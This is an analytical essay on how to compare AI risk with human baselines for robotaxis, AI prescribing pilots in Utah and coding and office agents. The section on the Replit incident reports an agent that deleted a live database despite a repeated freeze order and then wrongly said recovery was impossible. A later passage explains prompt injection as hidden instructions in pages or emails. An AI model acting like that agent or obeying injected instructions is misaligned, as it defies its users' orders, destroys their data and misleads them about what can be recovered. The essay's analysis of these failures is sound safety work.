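One is the shift of risk onto children. Suppose 1,000 of today's 40,000 victims are schoolchildren, and the country has 50 million schoolchildren and 290 million other people. The cars would then kill 9,000 more children and 39,000 fewer other people a year. A child's yearly risk would rise by 180 in a million, while everyone else's would fall by about 134 in a million. In any single year, the child has the stronger complaint. But even the children would be safer over a whole life, because 13 years at school would add about 2,300 in a million to a person's risk of dying on the road, and the other 65 years would subtract about 8,700 in a million.

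The fault also looks easy to repair. A company whose cars avoid every other kind of fatal crash could presumably make them stop at red lights, or at least keep them away from schools. The 10,000 deaths could then be reduced to almost none, and a regulator should insist on that. Most of the horror of the example seems to come from how easily these deaths could be prevented. If no repair or restriction were possible, refusing the cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year than allowing them, and avoiding terrible headlines would not justify that.

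Another of Koopman's examples is a better test of risk transfer. He imagines rich people riding in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk triples for pedestrians, who cannot afford to ride. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so about 22,600 would die in this scenario. If nobody else died, total road deaths would still fall by more than 17,000. The pedestrians would not move into the safer group as they got older. Koopman calls such clusters of risk "hot spots", and he points out that the industry uses the same idea when it boasts that computers never drive drunk.

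### The deaths that caution causes

None of the three incidents or series of incidents killed anyone. Distracted drivers killed 3,208 people in the United States in 2024, or about nine a day, and few of those deaths became national news. Skeptic calls the human driver the "control group" and argues that every report of a robotaxi's mistake should include how often people make the same one. Without that comparison, readers rely on the availability heuristic, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kahneman's example was the fear of buses in Israel during a period of suicide bombings, when the risk to any one passenger was small.

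On this view, every added threshold leads to deaths, but nobody can identify the victims. If Car A needs six months of work to satisfy the pedestrian rule, and Car B does not exist, about 24 people will die in crashes that Car A would have prevented. Their families will never know that a regulator could have saved them, while the families of pedestrians killed by Car A would know whom to blame. An official who fears criticism therefore has a reason to wait even when waiting kills more people.

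More thresholds also mean more false alarms. Suppose a fleet is as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups of road users, and a regulator tests each group separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one group wrongly appears worse off is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was above the human rate, based on three crashes. A regulator who applied a strict rule to that figure might have suspended a fleet that was making cyclists safer.

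Some requirements don't improve safety. Skeptic describes a New York bill that would require a human to drive every vehicle for hire. The bill's justification includes preserving drivers' livelihoods, which is a legitimate aim, but a safety regulator should not treat the requirement as a safety threshold.

Koopman accepts part of this. He writes that public acceptance will start with cars that save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other constraints, and that the industry can reduce losses further from there. His case for accepting fewer lives saved at first rests largely on a prediction that the public will otherwise turn against the technology. The evidence for that prediction is mixed, because the backlash mostly affected the company that deserved it. Cruise never recovered from its crash, but Waymo kept expanding and now operates in 15 metropolitan areas.

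A better argument for acting on known faults is that doing so causes little harm while fleets are small. Suppose the freeway ban moves two million miles a month from Waymo to human drivers, who kill one person per 200 million miles on such roads. Even if Waymo's cars would never have killed anyone, the ban would lead to one extra death in about eight years. With a fleet a thousand times as large, it would lead to ten a month. California also restricted only the driving it was worried about, and told Waymo what it had to show to regain permission. RAND's estimates of the harm from delay concern the arrival of the whole technology, which a freeway ban of a few months need not postpone, although requiring a human driver in every car would.

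### What people ask for

Liu and colleagues (2018) found the demand for a hundredfold improvement in safety in a survey in China. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about five and a half times as safe as human drivers by that measure. This is slightly better than the least that people in the study might tolerate, but far short of a hundredfold. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) traced Americans' high demands partly to a distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive more safely than average, which leaves them unimpressed by a car that is safer than the average driver.

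British surveys have found less extreme demands. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports what a representative sample of 1,000 people said in December 2024 about using an automated vehicle, depending on how it compared with a competent and careful driver.

| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
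| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

A small improvement on a good driver was therefore enough for most people. But the question was about riding in the vehicle, and someone who wouldn't ride in one might still be happy for others to. A second survey, in February 2025, was about introducing the vehicles widely on British roads. Support was almost twice as high if this would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as it was if it would leave them unchanged.

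The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with 84 people in all and drivers separated from non-drivers. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard. The share of those surveyed who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable standard for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards.

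That rise in support needs careful interpretation because the sample was small and unrepresentative of the country, and the organisers had shown participants a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. Support grew once participants understood the phrase that way. Without that guidance, some had taken it to mean the top 5% of drivers, while others had thought that half of all drivers qualified. When the researchers described road incidents, participants nearly always decided that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. A vehicle that met the legal standard could easily disappoint people with that expectation.

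Participants also cared about who does the checking. When asked which kind of evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world figures on crashes, injuries and deaths, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Nobody in the workshops wanted companies to set their own standards, which fits the view that Cruise's concealment was as serious as its crash.

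### Bias or reasonable caution

Some of the demand that automated vehicles be safer than human drivers, not just as safe, comes from underestimating current road casualties. In the December 2024 survey, 92% of people underestimated how many were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believes the average guess and wants automated vehicles to halve casualties has a target of about 5,700, which is 81% below the official figure.

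Most drivers could be right to believe they drive better than average, because a few bad drivers can raise the average number of crashes. Suppose 90 drivers each have 2 crashes over a long period and 10 bad drivers each have 12. The average is 3, so 90% of drivers are safer than average. A car that had 3 crashes over the same period would be 50% more dangerous than each of those 90 drivers. They would be right to refuse it for themselves, even though it would make the roads safer if the 10 bad drivers used it.

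People also tend to accept much larger risks when they choose them, roughly a thousand times larger by the engineer Chauncey Starr's 1969 estimate. Pedestrians don't choose to share the road with robotaxis or with drunk drivers, so a robotaxi replaces one imposed risk with another. That the risk is imposed is a good reason to require that it not rise for pedestrians, but doesn't by itself explain why it should have to fall by a factor of five, let alone a hundred.

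Uncertainty is a better reason for requiring a margin. Suppose the best estimate is that a new car is 20% safer than people, but the estimate could be wrong by 30 percentage points either way, so the car might be 10% more dangerous. A regulator who requires an estimate of at least 30% is only ensuring that the car is no more dangerous than people. The margin should shrink as the evidence improves, and one that stays the same regardless of the evidence looks more like bias. The British participants recognised this when they said they would want much stronger proof before deployment than after it. One compared the cars with aeroplanes, which people trust because of their long history.

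It is hard to defend requiring cars to be a hundred times as safe as human drivers before allowing them at all. Cars five times as safe would cut 40,000 deaths a year to 8,000, saving 32,000 lives. Making them a hundred times as safe would cut deaths to 400, saving another 7,600. A country that held out for the hundredfold improvement would lose 32,000 people for every year it could have had the fivefold one. It could instead allow the safer cars now and require them to improve, which the people in the workshops also expected.

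## AI that diagnoses and prescribes, compared with doctors

An AI system that prescribes can do harm by withholding a medicine as well as by choosing the wrong one. A patient whose blood-pressure tablets run out, for example, may have a stroke. A doctor with no free appointment for a month can do harm in the same way. This makes the human baseline harder to choose in medicine than on the road, where a parked car injures nobody.

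### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system looks up the latest prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and symptoms. It either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It may not change a dose, start a new drug or handle controlled substances.

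Since October 2026, a second company, Nolla Health, has gone further. Its AI assesses adults with acne and issues new prescriptions, though only for creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules, which the state calls "hard stops", block anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

In both pilots, physicians check the system less as it builds a record. Bruce (2026) reported the stages for Nolla in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

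| Physician review | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Afterwards, a sample | 5–10% a month | Weekly sample |

The state has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the 250 now applies to each group of medicines separately, so easy allergy renewals no longer count toward the total for blood thinners. The same document describes Nolla's checks a little differently than Bruce does, with two physicians approving each early prescription and a monthly audit of at least 10% in the last stage.

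Moving to the next stage takes more than reaching a given number of patients. Nolla's AI must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no hard stops. Doctronic's first benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, its rate of agreement with physicians and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later ones cover how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, patient satisfaction and renewal time. None of these benchmarks measures the rate of harm to patients.

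### Agreement with doctors and harm to patients

Doctors are sometimes wrong, so an AI system's agreement with them doesn't reliably show that it is safe. Medication errors cause an estimated 712 deaths a year in England and contribute to 1,708 more, according to *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* (Bone, 2026). In a hypothetical example, doctors decide 1,000 renewal requests and get 50 wrong. Four AI systems then decide the same requests.

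| System | Doctors' errors it repeats | New errors it makes | Agreement with doctors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 95% | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 95% | 100 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 94% | 10 |

Under a 95% agreement threshold, C passes even though it makes twice as many errors as the doctors, and D fails even though it makes only a fifth as many. More generally, suppose each request has two possible answers, one of which is right. If doctors err at a rate e and the AI disagrees with them at a rate d, the AI's error rate can be anywhere from the difference between e and d to their sum. When both are 5%, the AI's error rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

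Utah has partly dealt with this problem. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that reviewers examine each disagreement between Doctronic's AI and a physician and score its risk with a published academic method. Such a review could distinguish B from C. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state reports that case analyses submitted by Doctronic rated the incidents between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". But a review of disagreements cannot find the errors that the AI and the physician share, which are all of A's errors and half of B's. Physicians may also share more of the AI's errors if they see its recommendation before making their own decision.

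Shared errors are discovered only when a patient is harmed and somebody connects the harm to the prescription. Doctronic must report any bad outcome of a renewal that it learns of, but a patient who bleeds on a blood thinner will go to a hospital, which may never tell the company. According to MeriTalk SLG, the state's planned measures include safety outcomes, costs and whether patients keep taking their medicine. The state could measure safety much better by matching patients to hospital and pharmacy records than by relying on what the company hears.

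It still makes sense to start by measuring agreement with doctors, because serious harm from a routine prescription is rare. By the formula RAND used for road deaths, finding no serious harm in 500 patients would show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. A hundred cases are enough to expose a system that often disagrees with doctors. In the terms ISO used for cars, agreement is a leading measure and harm a lagging one. Utah uses harm mainly as a trigger for tighter oversight, since any severe adverse event in the Nolla pilot sends every prescription back to physicians for approval.

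The rule about hard stops is weaker than it sounds. If 300 people apply and 30 should be turned away, a system that catches all 30 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Testers can get better evidence by running the system on thousands of invented applicants who should be blocked, and the state says outside auditors will stress-test the safeguards.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot and recommending its immediate suspension. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a sound answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about the later stages, in which the AI is meant to authorise renewals independently. The state invited the board to examine the pilot's data, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics".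 Those figures would not settle the board's concern, because they can't distinguish B from C.

### Doctors and AI on the same cases

Comparing the error rates of doctors and AI in ordinary practice would be misleading because they see different patients. Utah's systems, for example, pass complicated cases to physicians. Suppose doctors make errors in 1% of simple cases and 6% of complicated ones, and a fifth of cases are complicated. Their overall error rate is 2%. An AI that takes only simple cases and makes errors in 1.5% of them looks safer than the doctors, but its error rate is 50% higher than theirs on the same kind of case. Tesla's Autopilot figures had the same flaw, since people used the software mostly on motorways.

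Doctronic's application cites a study that avoids this by comparing the AI and clinicians on the same 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and the treatment plans were in line in 99.2%. Treatment agreement was much higher because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, so an AI's measured agreement with doctors depends on which of the two is compared. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of cases, or about 34. Those cases would lower the AI's score on a simple measure of agreement, even though the reviewers thought it did better. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle co-wrote the study, so it is not independent evidence.

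When researchers already know the right diagnosis, they can score both an AI system and doctors against it. Microsoft did this with its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

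These are large differences, and the second result matters more for ordinary care. But the physicians' scores depend on what help they are allowed to use. In the first version of Microsoft's study, in 2025, doctors could not look anything up, and they solved only 20% of the journal's cases. In the later version they had reference materials and scored higher, though some of the improvement may come from using different doctors and cases. A generalist in a real hospital can also ask a specialist, which should raise the score further.

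Misdiagnosis and harm are different things. An emergency doctor who can't identify a patient's rare disease but admits the patient and calls a specialist may have done everything necessary. A doctor who correctly diagnoses indigestion but prescribes a drug that reacts with the patient's heart medicine has harmed the patient.

The NOHARM benchmark, introduced by Wu and colleagues in late 2025, measures harm directly. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. For each case, the researchers listed an average of about 42 things a doctor might do next, such as ordering a scan or stopping a drug. Specialists rated how helpful or harmful each option would be, with three ratings per option. Harmful options in a model's advice count against the model, as do important options it leaves out.

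The researchers tested 31 models. The worst gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 22% of cases, while the best scored 9.7 percentage points higher than generalist physicians on the benchmark's measure of safety. About three-quarters of the models' errors were omissions, so an AI that seldom recommends anything dangerous can still be unsafe, and checking only the prescriptions it issues would miss most of its errors. Scores on tests of medical knowledge predicted safety only moderately well, so a company can't substitute good exam results for this kind of comparison.

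Both studies leave out much of what goes wrong in diagnosing and treating real patients. Answers in a simulated case are accurate, but a real patient may forget to mention a medicine or play down their drinking. In the NOHARM cases, a doctor had already met the patient and picked out the relevant facts. The journal's puzzles nearly always involve a serious disease, so they can't show how often a system would alarm healthy people and send them for needless tests. Because nobody takes the medicine in a simulation, a benchmark measures only potential harm. Actual harm could differ because a pharmacist might catch a bad prescription or a patient might ignore good advice.

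### Benefits, risks and margins

Medical regulators have long had to decide whether to allow products that will hurt some of the people who use them. They weigh a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular group of patients, and consider the other treatments those patients could have. They don't require the drug to cause less harm than going without it, a test that chemotherapy would fail if one looked only at its side effects. *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), from CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, sets out a structured framework for this assessment and recommends repeating it throughout a drug's life. One of its case studies weighs the illness that a rotavirus vaccine prevents in small children against the vaccine's risk of causing a bowel obstruction.

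BMW's engineers borrowed a drug-assessment procedure for their cars, but a positive risk balance covers only harm, while drug regulators also weigh benefits. The two would cover the same things if untreated illness counted as harm. An assessment of Nolla's AI would then have to include the acne it clears up, the skin it irritates and the patients it wrongly turns away.

When a good treatment already exists, a company often runs a non-inferiority trial to show only that its new treatment is not much worse. Before the trial starts, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness or safety they would accept. The new treatment passes if the results make a loss as large as the margin implausible.

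Suppose that 4% of patients have a serious medication problem in the year after a doctor renews their prescription, and the margin for an AI is 2 percentage points. In an invented trial, doctors renew prescriptions for 1,000 patients, of whom 40 have such a problem, and the AI does so for another 1,000, of whom 44 do. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.044 − 0.040 ± 1.96 × √(0.044 × 0.956/1,000 + 0.040 × 0.960/1,000)

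which runs from 1.4 points better than the doctors to 2.2 points worse. Since 2.2 is more than 2, the AI fails. If the trial had 2,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from 0.8 points better to 1.6 worse, and the AI would pass.

An AI can pass a non-inferiority test even if the best estimate is that it harms four more patients in every 1,000 than doctors do. Non-inferiority is therefore a weaker condition than a positive risk balance. Doctors accept it when the new treatment has some other advantage, such as being cheaper or easier to get, and companies claim those same advantages for AI. The main ethical decision is then how large a margin to allow. If an antibiotic cures 80% of patients and a dummy pill 60%, a margin of 10 points ensures that a new antibiotic keeps at least half of the benefit. A margin of 25 points could let in a drug that is worse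 than the dummy pill. Fixing the margin in advance stops a company from choosing one to fit its results. Even then, standards can slip over repeated comparisons, for example if each new version of an AI only has to come within a margin of the last.

Utah also set its 95% threshold for Nolla in advance, which is good practice. But the threshold is for agreement, and nobody has said how many more patients the AI may harm than a doctor would.

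### Which doctor, or no doctor at all

Doctors' organisations tend to compare AI with good medical care. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as the right answer. Doctronic compares its AI with what patients get now. In its application, the company notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, whereas its AI must ask a full list of questions each time. The company also argues that many patients get no renewal at all. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States.

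The choice can reverse the result. Suppose an AI's renewals lead to 15 serious problems a year per 1,000 patients.

| The AI's patients would otherwise have had | Serious problems per 1,000 patients | Risk balance of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor with time and full records | 10 | negative |
| The doctor they would actually see | 20 | positive |
| No renewal | 60 | positive |

The first comparison is medicine's version of the "careful and competent driver" standard. It protects patients who already have a good doctor and gives developers a target. But it is hard to defend as a condition for allowing the AI at all where few patients can see such a doctor. In Utah, for example, all but five counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of their area, and some have no such physicians.

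Comparing the AI with no care has the opposite weakness, because almost any AI would pass. An AI that led to 50 problems per 1,000 patients would be better than going without. But if only a fifth of its users would have gone without, and the rest would have seen an ordinary doctor, they would have had 28 problems per 1,000 (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60), so the AI would nearly double the harm. The better AI, with 15 problems per 1,000, would do less harm than that mix. It would also do less harm than a mix of no renewal and doctors with time and records, if more than a tenth of its users would otherwise have had no renewal.

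So the most important number is the share of users who would have gone without, and the figure of 125,000 deaths is a poor guide to it. People stop taking medicines because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, and a quicker renewal does little about those. Someone who has never seen a doctor can't use Doctronic's service either, because they have no prescription to renew. If faster renewals prevented even 1% of the deaths, they would still save 1,250 lives a year, but that effect has to be shown.

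Measures other than AI could also help patients who would otherwise go without care. Doctors could write prescriptions that last a year, which would save a physician two hours a day, by one estimate in Doctronic's own application. Utah has already let pharmacists and nurse practitioners prescribe more. If either measure reached the same patients, the AI would have to be compared with it, just as a robotaxi has to be compared with ordinary cars that have emergency braking.

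With acne, both delay and treatment carry much less risk. According to Nolla's publicity, carried by Digital Media Net, the average wait for an American dermatologist is 36 days. Five weeks of untreated acne is unpleasant and occasionally leaves scars, and the approved creams are unlikely to do serious damage. The service starts at $4.99 a month, so it will probably attract people who would never have seen a doctor about a few spots. For them, the service should be compared with no care, and it looks worse on that comparison because sore skin from a cream they didn't need is added harm. Low prices can expose more people to the risks of prescriptions, as they can with rides.

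Doctors disagree about how much this matters. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called the renewal pilot "a dangerous first step", while Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that renewing prescriptions was not "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". Both could be right, since Steinbrook is thinking of the more autonomous systems that might follow.

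A randomised trial would remove the need to argue over which comparator to use. Utah could randomly assign half the people who ask for a renewal to the AI, leave the other half to do whatever they would have done without it, and follow both groups through hospital and pharmacy records. The second group would include patients of attentive doctors, patients of hurried doctors and people who give up, in their actual proportions. With the example's rates of 15 and 28 problems per 1,000, about 2,000 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 4,000 is roughly three times the 1,250 patients that the first two stages of Doctronic's pilot were originally meant to cover.

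## Coding and office agents, where the human baseline is unclear

Utah's prescribing systems each do one narrow job, so the state can at least ask how well doctors do the same job. A general-purpose agent takes actions itself to carry out many kinds of task, and nobody lists its uses in advance. Companies use such agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some also make payments. Nearly every term in the risk balance formula is hard to determine for such an agent.

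### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, nine days into the work the agent deleted the app's live database, along with the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself.

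The agent could delete the live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and the platform did not enforce it.

A large company would probably have given a new developer less access, or required a colleague to approve a destructive command. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) attribute 27 of the 199 agent incidents they analysed to "unchecked authority", where a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. But the only developer at a start-up often has access to everything, and SaaStr was building its app without a developer. Whether the agent had unusual powers therefore depends on which employee it is compared with.

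Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the incident offline to test its cause. They asked agents to repair a broken search function in a project whose tests used the live database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its repair wiped the records. In a matched version, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 with the temporary one.

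So the same agents had a harm rate of about 50% or zero, depending on what their tests could reach. Nobody has tried the same exercise with human developers, some of whom would surely run the tests without first reading the project's notes. Testing thirty developers on a copy of the project would be enough to give a rough human baseline for this one hazard.

Replit has since separated the two databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can only read a copy of the live database and cannot modify the original, while the app's owner can still switch on editing. The agent therefore now has less access than the person using it.

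Other companies have had similar losses. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, lost three months of customer data in nine seconds in April 2026. Crane blamed the AI tools, and many people online blamed Crane. For a risk balance, blame matters less than it seems, because customers lose their data either way. If people routinely give agents too much access, the resulting harm is an effect of deploying them.

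### Half the rate and five times the harm

Suppose a company's developers make 1,000 changes to its software each month, and 2 of them do harm, for example by charging customers twice. The company then replaces the developers with agents that make 10,000 changes a month, of which 1 in 1,000 does harm. The share of changes that do harm has halved, but the number of harmful changes has risen from 2 a month to 10.

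Whether this is a positive risk balance depends on whether people would otherwise have made the other 9,000 changes. If the company would have hired more developers to make them, the larger staff would have made 20 harmful changes a month, so the agents prevent 10. If nobody would have made them, the agents add 8 harmful changes a month. At these rates, agents that make more than 2,000 changes a month do more harm than the original developers did.

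Cheap robotaxi rides raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The highest estimate for extra household travel was 47%, whereas a company can easily increase its software output tenfold. The extra software changes presumably have some value, and the company may be right to accept 8 additional harmful changes in return. But it would then be weighing benefits against risks, as drug regulators do, and could not claim that its agents do less harm than people did.

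The comparison changes with the unit of exposure. Suppose also that the developers work 2,000 hours a month, that the agents run for 5,000, and that only 4,000 of the agents' changes do something the company needed.

| Harmful changes per | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 hours of work | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 changes the company needed | 2 | 2.5 |
| Month | 2 | 10 |

Harm per hour is a poor measure, because a worker who takes longer over the same job lowers the rate without making anyone safer. Harm per needed change is the best measure for a manager with a fixed amount of work. Customers, however, experience the total harm each month, and they don't care how many harmless changes were made.

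The kind of work matters as much as the unit. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found changes that could break other software relying on them in 3.45% of the files that agents edited and 7.40% of those that people edited. The figures by type of work are less favourable to agents.

| Type of work | Agents | People |
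|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Reorganising existing code | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer when they generate code and riskier when they maintain it. This overstates the agents' safety a little, because generating code includes performance improvements, where agents did more than four times as badly as people. If a company used agents only for new features and chores, they would break things more often than people do if chores made up more than about 52% of the work. The breakages counted are potential ones, and some would affect functions that nobody uses.

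An error rate per change also depends on whether "change" means every attempt or only the work that is saved. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of software written entirely by AI, found errors in 15 of 105 rounds of code writing, all of which the AI corrected before saving the work to the project's permanent record. Human developers also make and correct such errors, but nobody has a comparable count of them, so AI and human error rates can't yet be compared per attempt.

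### Which person, with which permissions

The best available comparison of agents with people uses contributors to popular open-source projects. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted how many accepted code changes the projects undid within 90 days. The human changes came from projects that also used agents, and from the same months as the agents' changes. Projects undid 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

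An average for "AI agents" would be misleading because Codex alone wrote more than half of the agents' changes. The human figure is also hard to apply elsewhere, because open-source contributors differ from a bank's senior engineers and from a contractor hired for a month. Developers also choose which jobs to give an agent, and if they pick the simple ones, the agent's record will overstate how good it is. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, and companies have since replaced most of those agents with newer versions.

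One could instead compare the agent with a careful professional, as Britain does for automated driving. Such a person would back up a database before changing it and ask before deleting anything. This standard is useful for judging a single incident, and Replit's agent clearly failed it. But nobody knows how often careful professionals make harmful changes, or how often careful drivers crash.

A company's record of harm by its own staff also depends on how their work is checked. Suppose developers write 10 harmful changes per 1,000 and their colleagues catch 8 of them in review, so that 2 get through. An agent writes only 4 per 1,000, but if the company lets it work without review, all 4 get through and it does twice as much harm as the developers. If review caught the same share of the agent's harmful changes, 0.8 would get through. A comparison of the workers themselves should give both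 the same permissions and review, but a company deciding whether to deploy the agent has to compare them under the conditions in which each would actually work.

Permissions matter even more in accounting, because one wrong payment can cost more than thousands of small errors. Wang and colleagues list an incident in which an agent with access to a cryptocurrency wallet transferred $441,000. In an invented example, a company pays 10,000 invoices a year, and its clerks make 20 wrong payments that lose $500 each. An agent makes only 5 such errors a year, but once in every 100,000 invoices it also misreads an amount and loses $400,000.

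| Expected yearly loss | Small errors | Large errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | $10,000 | – | $10,000 |
| Agent without a payment limit | $2,500 | $40,000 | $42,500 |
| Agent with a $5,000 limit | $2,500 | $500 | $3,000 |

The agent makes about a quarter as many mistakes as the clerks but loses more than four times as much money. A year's trial would probably not reveal the problem, because the large error has only a 10% chance of occurring in 10,000 invoices. If the agent can't make payments over $5,000 on its own, it loses less than a third of what the clerks do. Financial losses are also much easier to measure than harms such as leaked salaries or an employee being wrongly accused of fraud.

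### Success without a count of harm

Researchers often compare AI models with people, but usually to find out whether the models can do the work. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and found shortcomings that make many of the comparisons hard to trust. They ask researchers to report more about who took part and to test people and models under comparable conditions. Even with these improvements, the baselines would not measure harm unless researchers also recorded what went wrong.

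METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses one measure based on the length of task, in hours of work for a human professional, that a model completes 80% of the time (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). The tasks come mainly from software engineering. The measure does not distinguish between an agent that stops and asks for help in the other 20% of cases and one that deletes a database.

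GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers a wider range of office work. Experienced professionals compare documents made by models and by people in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. A dull presentation can lower this score as much as a dangerously wrong set of accounts.

Some newer studies measure something closer to harm. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) traced more than 60 million bug fixes to the previous change made to the same file. Each of three agents had made that previous change less often than its share of all changes would predict. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the share of agents' contributions linked to later bugs fell over time, though only one of the quarterly falls was statistically significant. Both results are encouraging about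 ordinary defects, but they count all bugs equally, whether a misaligned button or a leak of medical records.

Incident catalogues record serious harm but not how much agents are used. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public reports in *The Agent Incident Registry* and warn that failure rates can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident. In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, or about seven times as many per year, but the rate per task fell if companies' use of agents grew by more than that.

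Catalogues also depend on what people report, and a clerk who deletes the wrong folder rarely makes the news. When a finished season of a Swedish television programme was deleted, one headline blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

### Where driving is a poor guide

A robotaxi usually replaces a journey that somebody would have made anyway, but SaaStr's app might never have existed without Replit's agent, because Lemkin was building it without a developer. If the alternative is that nobody does the work, the human baseline for harm is zero, and every agent fails because none can do less harm than that. Medicine is different because leaving patients untreated also harms them, whereas going without another app doesn't make anyone ill.

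Agents also face opponents who adapt to them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping that an agent will follow them. Prompt injections caused 82 of the 199 incidents in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, more than any other cause, but most of those 82 were demonstrations by researchers. Of the 72 incidents that harmed somebody in practice, only 2 were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker.

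That record is good evidence that careless access is the more urgent problem today, but weak evidence about next year, because thieves will have more reason to attack agents once more of them control money. A self-driving car's crash rate stays informative for longer, because roadworks don't move in response to a change in the car's software. When Wang and colleagues recreated incidents in which agents followed untrusted instructions, the rate of harm ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company could lose much of its protection just by switching to a cheaper model.

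The maker of an automated driving system can test it within its operational design domain. A general-purpose agent has no such boundary unless somebody imposes one. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Even judging whether a result is correct is often hard, since the same request can have several acceptable answers. The paper cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of the tests covered matters such as security, speed or recovery from faults.

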